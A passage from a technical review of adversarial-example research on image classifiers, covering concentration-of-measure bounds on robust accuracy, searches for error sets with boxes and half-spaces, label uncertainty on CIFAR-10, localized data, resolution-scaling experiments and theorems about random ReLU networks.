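4. They varied the number of images in the clusters to find the set with at least the required error rate that grew least when widened.

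Errors should stay away from dense groups of images, because widening an error set next to such a group quickly takes in the whole group. As the number of boxes T grows, with at least T⁴ images, the best set of this kind approaches the best set of any kind. The experiments used 10 boxes for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10, because with more boxes the sets overfit the training images.

For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 per pixel, the search found a set that contained 5.9 percent of the test images. Counting images that such a change could move into the set, the figure rose to 18.1 percent. A classifier that made errors only on this set would have a robust accuracy of about 82 percent. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of about 47 percent, but it also misclassified more of the unaltered images, 12.7 percent. At a similar error rate, the search found a set that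 allows a robust accuracy of 71 percent.

For Euclidean distance, they used balls instead of boxes, placing each ball in turn at the best position around a training image. On CIFAR-10, widening an error set by 0.49 raised its share of the images only from 5.1 to 5.8 percent. On MNIST, they found a set with 1.1 percent of the images that grew to 2.1 percent when widened by 1.5. The best trained network they knew of at that distance had an error within 1.5 of 20 percent of images.

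### What a restricted search can show

The best possible error set is at least as good as any set the search finds, apart from sampling error. The true limit on robust accuracy may therefore be higher than the estimate, but it is unlikely to be much lower. The search can show that the geometry leaves room for improvement, but not that a trained network has reached the limit, because a better error set may lie outside the family of shapes searched.

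Mahloujifar and colleagues overlooked this on MNIST. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network succeeded for 10.7 percent of images, while the best set of boxes grew to cover 8.3 percent. They concluded that the network was close to the limit, but results with a different shape showed two years later that it was not.

### Half-spaces find more room

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched only half-spaces. They first extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to stretched Gaussian distributions, whose spread differs between directions. With Euclidean distance, the error set that grows least is a half-space along the direction of greatest variation, as in the MNIST example. If s is the standard deviation in that direction, at least half of the data lies within

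−sΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error, and no smaller distance holds for every error set. For noise that is equally strong in all directions, s is the σ of the earlier formula.

By this result, the 1/√d law fails when one direction keeps a fixed share of the total variance as d grows. The typical distance of a point from the centre of the data is the square root of the total variance. If all d directions have equal variance, the limit for a 1 percent error rate is 2.33/√d of that distance. If the direction with the largest variance has a tenth of the total, the limit is 2.33 × √0.1, or about 74 percent of that distance, however large d is. For stretched Gaussian data, the total variance divided by the largest variance takes the place of d.

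When an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the best direction is different. The attacker can shift a weighted sum of the pixels by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account. A half-space is therefore hard to reach if the images vary a lot along its direction and that sum is small, which favours directions that involve few pixels. For example, if a classifier is wrong exactly when one corner pixel is brighter than some threshold, a change of 8 levels can cause an error only in images where that pixel is already within 8 levels of the threshold.

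Prescott and colleagues started from the principal components and raised their weights to various powers, which can shift the emphasis towards a few pixels. For each resulting direction, they placed a plane so that the required share of training images lay beyond it. They then kept the half-space that grew least.

A test of the method used Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the exact answer is known. An error set with 5 percent probability must grow to at least 25.95 percent when expanded by a distance equal to one coordinate's standard deviation. The half-space search found a set that grew to 26.4 percent. The best set of boxes grew to 89.8 percent, so the box search missed most of the achievable robustness.

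The difference was also large for images. The table gives the share of test images within a given distance of an error, at error rates of about 1 percent on MNIST and 5 to 6 percent on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 18.1% | 6.3% |
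| CIFAR-10, 16 levels | 28.8% | 7.3% |

At 8 levels, the geometry of CIFAR-10 therefore allows a classifier with about 5 percent error to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.7 percent, only about one percentage point below its ordinary accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, the possible robust accuracy is above 98 percent, compared with 89 percent for Mądry and colleagues' network.

Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets. The evidence is strong because most weaknesses of the method bias it against this conclusion. A restricted shape or an imperfect search can only make the limit look lower than it is. Sampling error could make it look higher, but the results on fresh images varied by only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points across five random splits.

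### Errors on ambiguous images

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, to show that the distant half-spaces are unlikely places for a classifier's errors. The error set that grows least when nearby points are added to it is a half-space on the far side of one cloud, away from the other class. Every point there has the same label as its neighbours, so even a nearest-neighbour classifier would get them right. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where errors are closer to the rest of the data.

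Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for error sets that resemble the errors of trained networks. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how a group of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If the official label is "cat", and 70 percent of people chose "cat" while 30 percent chose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.6. A score of 0 means that everyone chose the official label, 1 means that another label was equally popular, and 2 means that everyone chose the same other label.

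More than 80 percent of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2 percent score above 0.7. Zhang and Evans also report about 400 images above 1.2, which cannot be right if only about 200 score above 0.7. The average score is below 0.1 for all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images misclassified by the most robust networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The images that more accurate networks misclassified were generally more ambiguous.

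The search again used balls or cubes, placed one at a time, but now required the error set to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For changes of up to 8 levels and an error rate of 8 percent, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell from 90 to about 82 percent. The best trained model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66 percent, also with about 8 percent error.

| CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8 levels | Ordinary error | Robust accuracy |
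|---|---|---|
| Possible according to Mahloujifar and colleagues, boxes | 5.9% | 82% |
| Possible according to Mahloujifar and colleagues, boxes | 14.2% | 71% |
| Possible according to Prescott and colleagues, half-spaces | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Possible according to Zhang and Evans, labels ignored | 8% | 90% |
| Possible according to Zhang and Evans, ambiguous errors only | 8% | 82% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 12.7% | 47% |
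| Best trained model in 2021 | 8% | 66% |

The 2021 model fell 34 points short of perfect robust accuracy. Its ordinary errors account for 8 of these points, concentration for about 2, and the requirement that errors be ambiguous for another 8. The remaining 16 are unexplained, though models trained since 2021 may have narrowed that gap.

The method does not prove that 82 percent is the maximum at this error rate, although Zhang and Evans describe it as the most one can hope for. An earlier search using boxes also gave a limit of 82 percent, at a lower error rate, until a search using half-spaces found a higher one. A better search could raise the limit again by finding a set of ambiguous images that grows less. The limit also applies only to classifiers whose errors are at least as ambiguous as those of existing networks.

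A further experiment suggests that ambiguous images explain only a little of the network's vulnerability to attack. Zhang and Evans let a robust network decline to answer on the 2 percent of images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5 to 60.4 percent, close to the 60.7 percent it would have reached if every declined image had been vulnerable. Most of the ambiguous images were therefore vulnerable, but they made up less than 2 points of the 40.5 percent of images on which attacks had succeeded. People agreed more on the labels of the other vulnerable images.

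### Robust classifiers need localized data

These experiments measure how fast a given error set grows. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) instead start from a robust classifier and derive what the data must look like. Because they use the corrupted-instance definition of an error and allow the labels to be uncertain, their argument does not need to assume that the classifier makes ordinary errors.

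Pal and colleagues answer that the data must be localized, meaning that nearly all of it lies in a region of exponentially small volume. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because localized data need not be concentrated in the sense of the concentration function. Conversely, the uniform distribution over a sphere's surface is highly concentrated in that sense but not localized, because no small part of the surface contains most of it.

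Suppose all data lies inside a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against Euclidean perturbations of length ε. Then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of the images lies in a region whose volume is at most

C exp(−εd),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class.

The proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a widened set to the volumes of the set and the ball that widens it. Let A be the region assigned to the class. An image is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. The safe images therefore lie in a smaller region, A shrunk by ε on all sides. If we widen this smaller region by ε, it still fits inside A, so by the inequality

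(volume of A)^(1/d) ≥ (volume of shrunken A)^(1/d) + ε(volume of unit ball)^(1/d).

Since A is no larger than the unit ball, the shrunken region has at most (1 − ε)^d times the volume of A, and (1 − ε)^d is less than exp(−εd). For a robust classifier, a fraction 1 − δ of some class lies in such a region, so that class is localized.

The condition is fairly easy to meet in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions with an ε of 0.1, the region may have no more than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the volume of A. A ball of radius 0.9 has less than that fraction of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Data spread evenly over the smaller ball is therefore localized, but two classes that each fill half of it are as hard to separate robustly as before.

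Pal and colleagues infer from human vision that natural images are localized, since people classify them well and small perturbations seldom fool them. They first write that image datasets "might be concentrated" but later treat this as known. The theorem supports the inference only to the extent that people are robust at the distance in question. Trained networks provide weaker support. For K equally common classes and a robust error of δ, the theorem also shows that every class is localized, but up to a fraction Kδ of each class may lie outside its small region. With ten classes, this result is informative only if δ is below 10 percent.

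### When localization is enough

Localization does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. Suppose each class has a region containing at least a fraction 1 − δ of that class, and at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2ε of another class's region. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

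The classifier gives each point the label of the region within ε of it. If an attacker moves an image by ε, the image is still within ε of its own region. The label becomes ambiguous only if the image is also within ε of another region, which means it started within 2ε of that region. By assumption, at most a share γ of each class is that close to another region. The argument uses only the separation between the regions, so it would work even if their volumes were large.

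The two concentric spheres meet this condition for any ε below 0.15, with δ and γ equal to zero. This is consistent with Głuch and Urbanke's perfect classifier for that task. Localized, well-separated data makes a robust classifier possible, but a learning algorithm still has to find it.

Pal and colleagues also construct an example on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 radians of the north pole, with its points' angles from the pole distributed uniformly over that range. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary at the edge of the first class separates the two. An attacker who can move a point by 0.01 radians can bring a tenth of the first class to the boundary and, in high dimension, almost none of the second. The robust error is therefore about 5 percent, however large d is. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no limit here because the density of the first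 class grows without bound towards the pole.

### A classifier built on subspaces

To turn this into a working method, Pal and colleagues assume that each class lies close to a low-dimensional flat subspace. Their classifier represents an input as a combination of a few training images plus a small remainder, then predicts the most common label among those images.

The guarantee comes from the geometry of this calculation. The training images define a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each face corresponds to a group of training images. The classifier multiplies the input by a constant and finds the closest point of the polytope. It uses the same training images for all inputs whose closest point lies on the same face, and gives them the same label. The region in which the prediction cannot change is therefore a polyhedron that extends outward from the face. It can reach much farther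 in some directions than in others, whereas the region guaranteed by randomized smoothing is a ball.

Pal and colleagues compared their method with smoothing on MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1. Smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10 percent, the level of chance, at a radius of about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed network using only perturbed images that lay inside their own method's polyhedra. At a distance of about 0.4, the network's accuracy was below chance, while their classifier could still recover the right class. This test favours their method by design, because its answer cannot change within those polyhedra. They also looked for perturbations that smoothing certifies and their method does not, and treat the two guarantees as complementary.

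The method needs clean training images that lie exactly on the subspaces. Pal and colleagues note that real datasets may not have this structure, and they hope to extend the approach to curved surfaces.

### Is lower test error the remedy?

In the online discussion of *Adversarial Spheres*, one commenter suggested that adversarial vulnerability and test error may be a single problem. Another participant replied that, if so, ordinary progress in accuracy would also make systems safer, and work on robustness would make them more capable. The first commenter also cited a finding by Ekin Cubuk and co-authors (2017) that accuracy under attack correlates strongly with accuracy on clean images.

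The measurements are evidence against the strong form of this claim. On MNIST, the ordinary network has half the test error of the adversarially trained one, but its nearest errors are much closer, so a lower error rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a larger distance. Error and distance can still be correlated across many networks, because a change in the training method can change both in ways that the overall trend does not predict.

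Another drawback of adversarial training is that making a classifier more robust to small perturbations tends to reduce its ordinary accuracy, an observation Ford and colleagues cite from Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors (2018). Tsipras and co-authors also proved that in some tasks no classifier can be both accurate and robust, though Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that their proof used a different definition of an adversarial example.

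Ford and colleagues reply that robustness may still have a hard limit, which current classifiers may not have approached. A classifier below the limit can become more robust if its errors move farther from the data, even if it makes a few more of them, so the observed loss of accuracy does not refute the bound.

The reply is logically sound, but the later measurements suggest that the limit matters little for these datasets. At an error rate of 8 percent, the geometry of CIFAR-10 limits robust accuracy to about 90 percent. Removing every ordinary error would raise that limit by 10 points, but the best model of 2021 was 24 points below the 90 percent limit. Such a model would gain most by moving its errors farther from the data, and reducing their number would help only if the remaining errors also moved away.

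Pal and colleagues similarly note that people sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6 but still seem very robust to small perturbations. If that is right, a nonzero error rate does not necessarily make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations of natural images, and the low robustness of trained networks needs another explanation.

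## The same pictures at rising resolution

Training classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions is a better way to test how the distance to the nearest error changes with the dimension than using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those datasets each come in one size, so measurements on either alone cannot show the change. Comparing the two helps little, because digits and colour photographs differ in many ways besides their number of pixels.

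With pixel values on a fixed scale, the 1/√d law for the sphere predicts that the distance to the nearest error stays constant as d grows, at a given error rate. The mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared distance divided by d, should then fall like 1/d.

### Repeated pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels a side to 56 and 112 by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They trained networks at all three sizes, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger input. Without adversarial training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool.

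They also proved that larger digits need not have this weakness. A classifier for enlarged images can average each b × b block and pass the result to a classifier for small images. The smallest perturbation that shifts a block's average by a given amount changes all b² copies of the pixel by that amount, so it is b times as long as the matching perturbation of the small image. Any classifier for large images can also classify small ones after enlarging them, so repeating pixels cannot add robustness beyond this factor of b. The limit on distance is therefore exactly b times as large, and the MSE at the limit stays the same.

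The adversarially trained networks followed this rule. Each doubling of the images' side length doubled the perturbation needed to fool a given share of them. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the limit, but the doubling is weak evidence for that, because a classifier far below the limit would scale the same way if it had learned to average each block.

They also compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that image complexity matters more than the number of pixels.

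### Gradients that grow with the input

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, looked for the cause in the classifier instead of the data. They started from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the average size of a weight is fixed, so shifting each of the d inputs by ε changes a weighted sum in proportion to εd. In practice, the random weights at the start of training have a size of about 1/√d, which keeps the sum from growing with d, so the change is of the order of ε√d. For an ε of 0.01, the change is about 0.4 with 3,072 inputs and 3.5 with 196,608. The sum itself has a typical size of 1 if the inputs do.

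Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for nearly all standard ReLU networks with random initial weights. The derivative of an output with respect to one input is a sum over all paths between them. Each weight in a unit with k inputs has variance 2/k, and the ReLU blocks about half of the signals. The growing number of paths offsets the shrinking weights in every layer except the first, so the derivative has size 1/√d whatever the architecture.

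The gradient over all d inputs therefore has the same Euclidean length in every dimension, so a perturbation of fixed length changes the output by about the same amount. This gives the constant distance that the sphere bound predicts, but the argument relies on the network's weights and assumes nothing about the data. Even an experiment that confirmed the 1/√d law exactly would not by itself show which of the two causes was responsible.

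The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained ones. They used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. All networks had the same number of parameters, and each filter covered about the same part of the picture at every size. After ordinary training, accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability to a fixed change per pixel grew with it.

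Adversarial training weakened this dependence. Strong enough training removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point. At a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

On the training images, the gradients became independent of the image size even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from its training points a network tends to return to the large gradients of its random initial weights. Networks were more robust when their layers averaged neighbouring values than when they skipped values or kept only the largest, although the gain was smaller than the paper's theory predicts.

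Copying pixels adds no new information, so another experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, both at 256 pixels a side and shrunk to lower resolutions. Vulnerability rose with resolution in much the same way. But with adversarial training, the full-size photographs allowed a better combination of accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones, so real detail can help a classifier resist attack.

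### Three datasets at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 coordinates. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to tell which of 10 generators made each one.

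For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of classifier. Three were convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50). The fourth added a small classifier to CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. Each kind had four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that applied JPEG compression to the input, and one that used another network to remove noise from the input. In total, they trained 64 networks per dataset and 192 overall.

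They attacked each network with a version of PGD that stops at the first error, using up to 5,000 steps and adjusting the step size to keep the perturbation small. For each network they reported the MSE at which the attack succeeds on 90 percent of the test images the network had classified correctly. The table gives this MSE and the corresponding Euclidean distance for the most robust network at each size.

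| Dataset | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | MSE, in millionths | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed | Distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | MSE, in millionths | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food-30 | Distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | MSE, in millionths | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB | Distance | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

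From the smallest to the largest size, the MSE fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 23-fold on ResynthDB (or 22-fold, since the paper gives two slightly different values for the last network). A typical change per pixel value shrank from 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels out of 255 on Food-30, and from 2.1 to less than half a level on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest there because the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are weak.

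### How the fall compares with 1/√d

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not compare how fast MSE falls with the theory, but their figures allow the comparison. The dimension rises 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels, so the 1/√d law predicts a 39-fold fall in MSE and a constant distance. On the sphere, the distance that covers 90 percent of points scales like the mean. For the most robust networks, MSE fell more slowly than predicted, and the distance grew by a factor of 1.3 on ResynthDB, 1.6 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30.

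Better accuracy explains only a small part of this growth. Networks for larger images usually made fewer ordinary errors, which raises the limit on distance. On the sphere, cutting the error rate from 20 to 5 percent would raise the limit for 90 percent of correctly classified points by about a third. A 2.6-fold increase would require an error rate below two in a million.

Shafahi and colleagues' rule for repeated pixels gives the opposite reference point, a constant MSE, and it applies approximately to real photographs too. A classifier for images of 256 pixels a side could average them down to 64 pixels and use the 64-pixel network. Fooling it would take about the same MSE as fooling the 64-pixel network. On Food-30, that is 3.7 times the MSE that the best 256-pixel network withstood. This classifier would have the 64-pixel network's lower accuracy, but it shows that nothing in the data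 requires the MSE to fall as resolution rises, so the measured fall must come from how the networks use the extra pixels.

The choice of network affects the comparison too. On Food-30, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size, so the 6-fold fall compares the same type of network throughout. On VegSeed, most of the fall happened between 64 and 128 pixels, where the most robust network changed from EfficientNet to ResNet-50. From 128 to 400 pixels, the MSE for ResNet-50 fell only 2.3-fold, while the dimension rose almost 10-fold.

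On ResynthDB, the most robust network at 400 pixels was the CLIP classifier with JPEG compression. Compression can hide errors from a gradient search without removing them, so this network's robustness may be overstated. Without it, the best MSE would have fallen 48-fold, slightly more than the theory predicts. The MSE of several individual networks fell much further, including more than 300-fold for the adversarially trained MobileNet. On Food-30, the MSE of all 16 networks fell between about 5-fold and 28-fold, so no single exponent fits all these results.

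The CLIP classifier also resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its network always receives 150,528 numbers. The number of network inputs therefore cannot explain why the undefended version's MSE fell more than 6-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB. Finer detail in the larger pictures may have contributed. If the attack changed pixels before the resizing, finer control over the perturbation may also have contributed.

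The adversarial training may have favoured small images. Its attacks took 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had that length, as is usual for Euclidean attacks, the training perturbations could be no longer than 2 at any resolution. A perturbation of length 2 has an MSE of 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8 millionths at 400. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead kept the change per pixel constant, which may help explain why strong adversarial training removed the effect of image size in their experiment.

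### Forcing a chosen wrong answer

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran attacks that pushed the networks toward a particular wrong class. Averaged over the target classes, the MSE was 2.2 to 3.9 times that of an attack that accepts any wrong class. As the images grew, this ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on ResynthDB.

They offer a theorem on the cube to explain why the ratio should fall. If every class takes up at least a share V₀ of the cube, expanding any class's region by a distance of √(ln(1/V₀)/π) makes it fill at least half of the cube. The argument for untargeted attacks then applies. If V₀ is 1 percent, the extra distance is 1.2, regardless of the cube's dimension.

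The theorem holds the MSE fixed as d grows, so the untargeted distance grows like √d and this extra distance becomes negligible by comparison. If the untargeted distance instead stays constant, as the 1/√d law implies, the extra distance does not become negligible. On Food-30, it grew from 1.7 to 3.2. The theorem also assumes that each class has a bounded density, which the paper's own measurements call into question.

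### Measuring the volume of an image class

Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized in an exponentially small volume. To test whether image classes are localized this way, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class in a box aligned with the class's principal components. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λd), so a larger λ means a smaller volume per dimension.

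| Dataset | Average λ per class, 32 pixels | Average λ per class, 96 pixels | λ for the whole dataset, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The estimated volume shrinks faster than exponentially with d, because even a constant λ would make it shrink exponentially, and λ rises. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of a box's side lengths falls from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.054 at 96.

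With volumes this small, the cube theorem becomes uninformative. It guarantees nearby changes of label only for an MSE above λ/π, which is 0.58 for the average VegSeed class at 64 pixels, whereas two images of random noise differ by an MSE of only about 0.17. The attacks succeeded at an MSE below 0.001, and at smaller values as resolution rose, so the theorem does not explain why these networks are vulnerable.

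The volume estimates are less reliable than the attack results. A box has zero volume unless the class has more images than each image has coordinates, and a 96-by-96-pixel image has 27,648 coordinates. VegSeed has only 300 images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore stopped at 96 pixels and made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The width of the box in nearly all directions thus depends on these operations as well as on how real images differ. They describe the extra images as a numerical device and do not claim that these images represent the true distribution.

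The number of images also affects the estimate. For pure noise, a sample of 30,000 would shrink the typical side of the box by about 3 percent at 32 pixels and by about a third at 96. This bias is much smaller than the 8-fold fall for VegSeed. The true bias may be larger, though, because altered copies of the same photograph are not independent samples.

A small volume alone is also weak evidence about robustness. Repeating pixels reduces the volume of every class to zero without changing the relative limit on distance. The separation between classes matters more, and the boxes do not measure it. At 96 pixels, the typical side of a class's box was 55 percent as long as the whole dataset's on VegSeed and 79 percent as long on ResynthDB, so the boxes of different classes may overlap heavily.

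### The region a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to how a network represents each class. They study the region of inputs that the network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9, which includes images no person would recognise. They hypothesise that this region extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it.

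To sample the region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it by gradient ascent until the network's confidence passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is now the variance along the i-th principal component. If all the variance lies in one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over k directions, the ratio is k.

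For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95 percent accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP gave similar results, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid to show how dimension could affect distance. Suppose the region is a k-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The mean squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then about

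(D − k)/6 + [max(0, √(k/6) − R)]²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − k directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, and the second from the distance that remains within its own k directions. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 for small k and, with the large radii they chose, about 50 when k equals D. (The formula gives only 11 in the second case because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, but an exact calculation agrees with 50.)

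A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the usual limit in robustness tests, moves it a distance of only 1.7. The ellipsoid therefore illustrates a trend but does not explain why attacks find errors so close.

The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most trained to be robust. The more robust a network was, the lower its participation ratio and the farther its regions lay from random noise. In the most robust networks, the ratio averaged about 250 over the ten classes. For a few classes it was near or below 140, and samples from those regions looked like recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Seven or more ImageNet networks showed the same trends. For one CIFAR-10 class, the region's distance from real photographs of other classes also closely tracked its distance from noise.

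The sampling method produces part of this correlation. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's. A short search from noise ends at an image that is still nearly all noise, so a region close to the starting points will appear to have a very high dimension. The high ratio and the short distance are therefore not independent findings, though the result does show that this network assigns a class with high confidence to slightly altered noise.

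The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks. They typically give correctly classified images a probability of 60 to 70 percent, while ordinary networks often give them 95 percent or more. For a robust network, the region therefore leaves out many real images of the class, and this selection may itself lower the ratio.

The sphere theorem limits the distance to the nearest error for any classifier with a given error rate on the data. Salvatore and colleagues instead consider how a network classifies all possible inputs, nearly all of which the data distribution would never produce. They argue that a network could classify every real photograph correctly and still be vulnerable, because the region it labels "cat" could pass close to every photograph of a dog. They consider the dimension of this region more useful because training can reduce it, while the number of pixels is fixed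 and real images already have a low dimension. But they have no theorem that links this dimension to the distance for an actual network, and the comparison across networks does not show which of the two causes the other.

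## Networks with random weights and networks trained by gradient descent

The sphere theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error using the classifier's error rate, regardless of how the classifier works. Other theorems use properties of the network instead of test error. They show that, for any given input x, most networks with random weights change their answer within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d of x, and that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

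In these theorems, a network with random weights outputs a single number whose sign is its answer, and a perturbation succeeds if it reverses that sign. The network has not learned a task, so its answers are neither right nor wrong.

### A single step in a two-layer network

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with independent normal weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They followed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and proved that it nearly always reverses the sign after a path of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the two-layer case to wide networks and showed that one ordinary gradient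 step is enough. Their network has h hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√h) Σ aⱼψ(wⱼ·x).

Each weight vector wⱼ has d independent normal entries with variance 1/d, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function. The input has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1.

1. The output is of order one. Each wⱼ·x is a standard normal number, and the random signs make the sum approximately normal with mean zero. For ReLU units its variance is 1/2.
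2. The gradient is also of order one. It equals (1/√h) Σ aⱼψ′(wⱼ·x)wⱼ. About half of the ReLU units are active, and each wⱼ has a length of about 1, so the gradient's squared length is about 1/2.
3. The gradient hardly changes over short distances. A perturbation δ changes a typical wⱼ·x by only about ‖δ‖/√d, so few units switch on or off. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 1 at right angles to x switches about 0.6 percent of them and changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length.

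The function is therefore almost linear near x, and the distance to a change of sign is about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. For ReLU units, this ratio has the distribution of the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Its median is 0.67 and its mean is 0.80, and it is below 2.6 for 99 percent of networks. The same is true of a random linear classifier. The median perturbation is therefore 1.2 percent of the input's length in 3,072 dimensions and 0.17 percent in 150,528.

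The direction of the step matters, because in 3,072 dimensions a step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the output by only about 0.013. However, the best direction depends little on the input. Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU units the direction Σ aⱼwⱼ, which is the same for every x, would work in place of the gradient.

The calculation supports the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, at least for untrained networks. It also weakens the objection that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of a network. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, the step of length 1 switches nearly 60 of them and so crosses nearly 60 boundaries between pieces, but the gradient barely changes.

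The proof for ReLU units requires h to be somewhat larger than d but less than exponential in a small power of d. In experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step reversed the sign for all 10,000 samples once d and h were both above 50. The step size needed was roughly constant in both d and h. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, behaved the same way but needed larger d and h before the sign could be reversed for every sample.

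### More layers and any width

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the same order, ‖x‖/√d, for ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. The constant factor grows exponentially with the number of layers. Layer widths may vary, but the narrowest layer must not be too small compared with the widest. Even with one hidden layer, the proof requires the narrowest layer to exceed roughly the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest, which would take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ inputs. The experiments suggest that the behaviour starts at ordinary sizes, so this requirement probably comes from the method of proof.

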